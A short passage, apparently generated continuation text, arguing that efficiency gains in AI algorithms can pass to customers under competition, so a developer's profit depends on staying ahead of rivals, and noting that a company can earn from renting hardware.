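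Fast research doesn't guarantee a profit either, because competition can pass all the gains to customers. Suppose every developer's algorithms become six times as efficient and prices fall to a sixth. Each unit of work then needs a sixth of the compute but also brings in a sixth of the revenue, so each dollar of compute earns the same as before, however much usage rises. If only one developer makes the gain, it can hold its prices and keep the savings until its competitors catch up. Profit therefore depends more on being ahead of other developers than on how fast the whole field improves.

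A company can also earn a lot from its hardware when its research is weak, as SpaceX does by renting chips to Anthropic.
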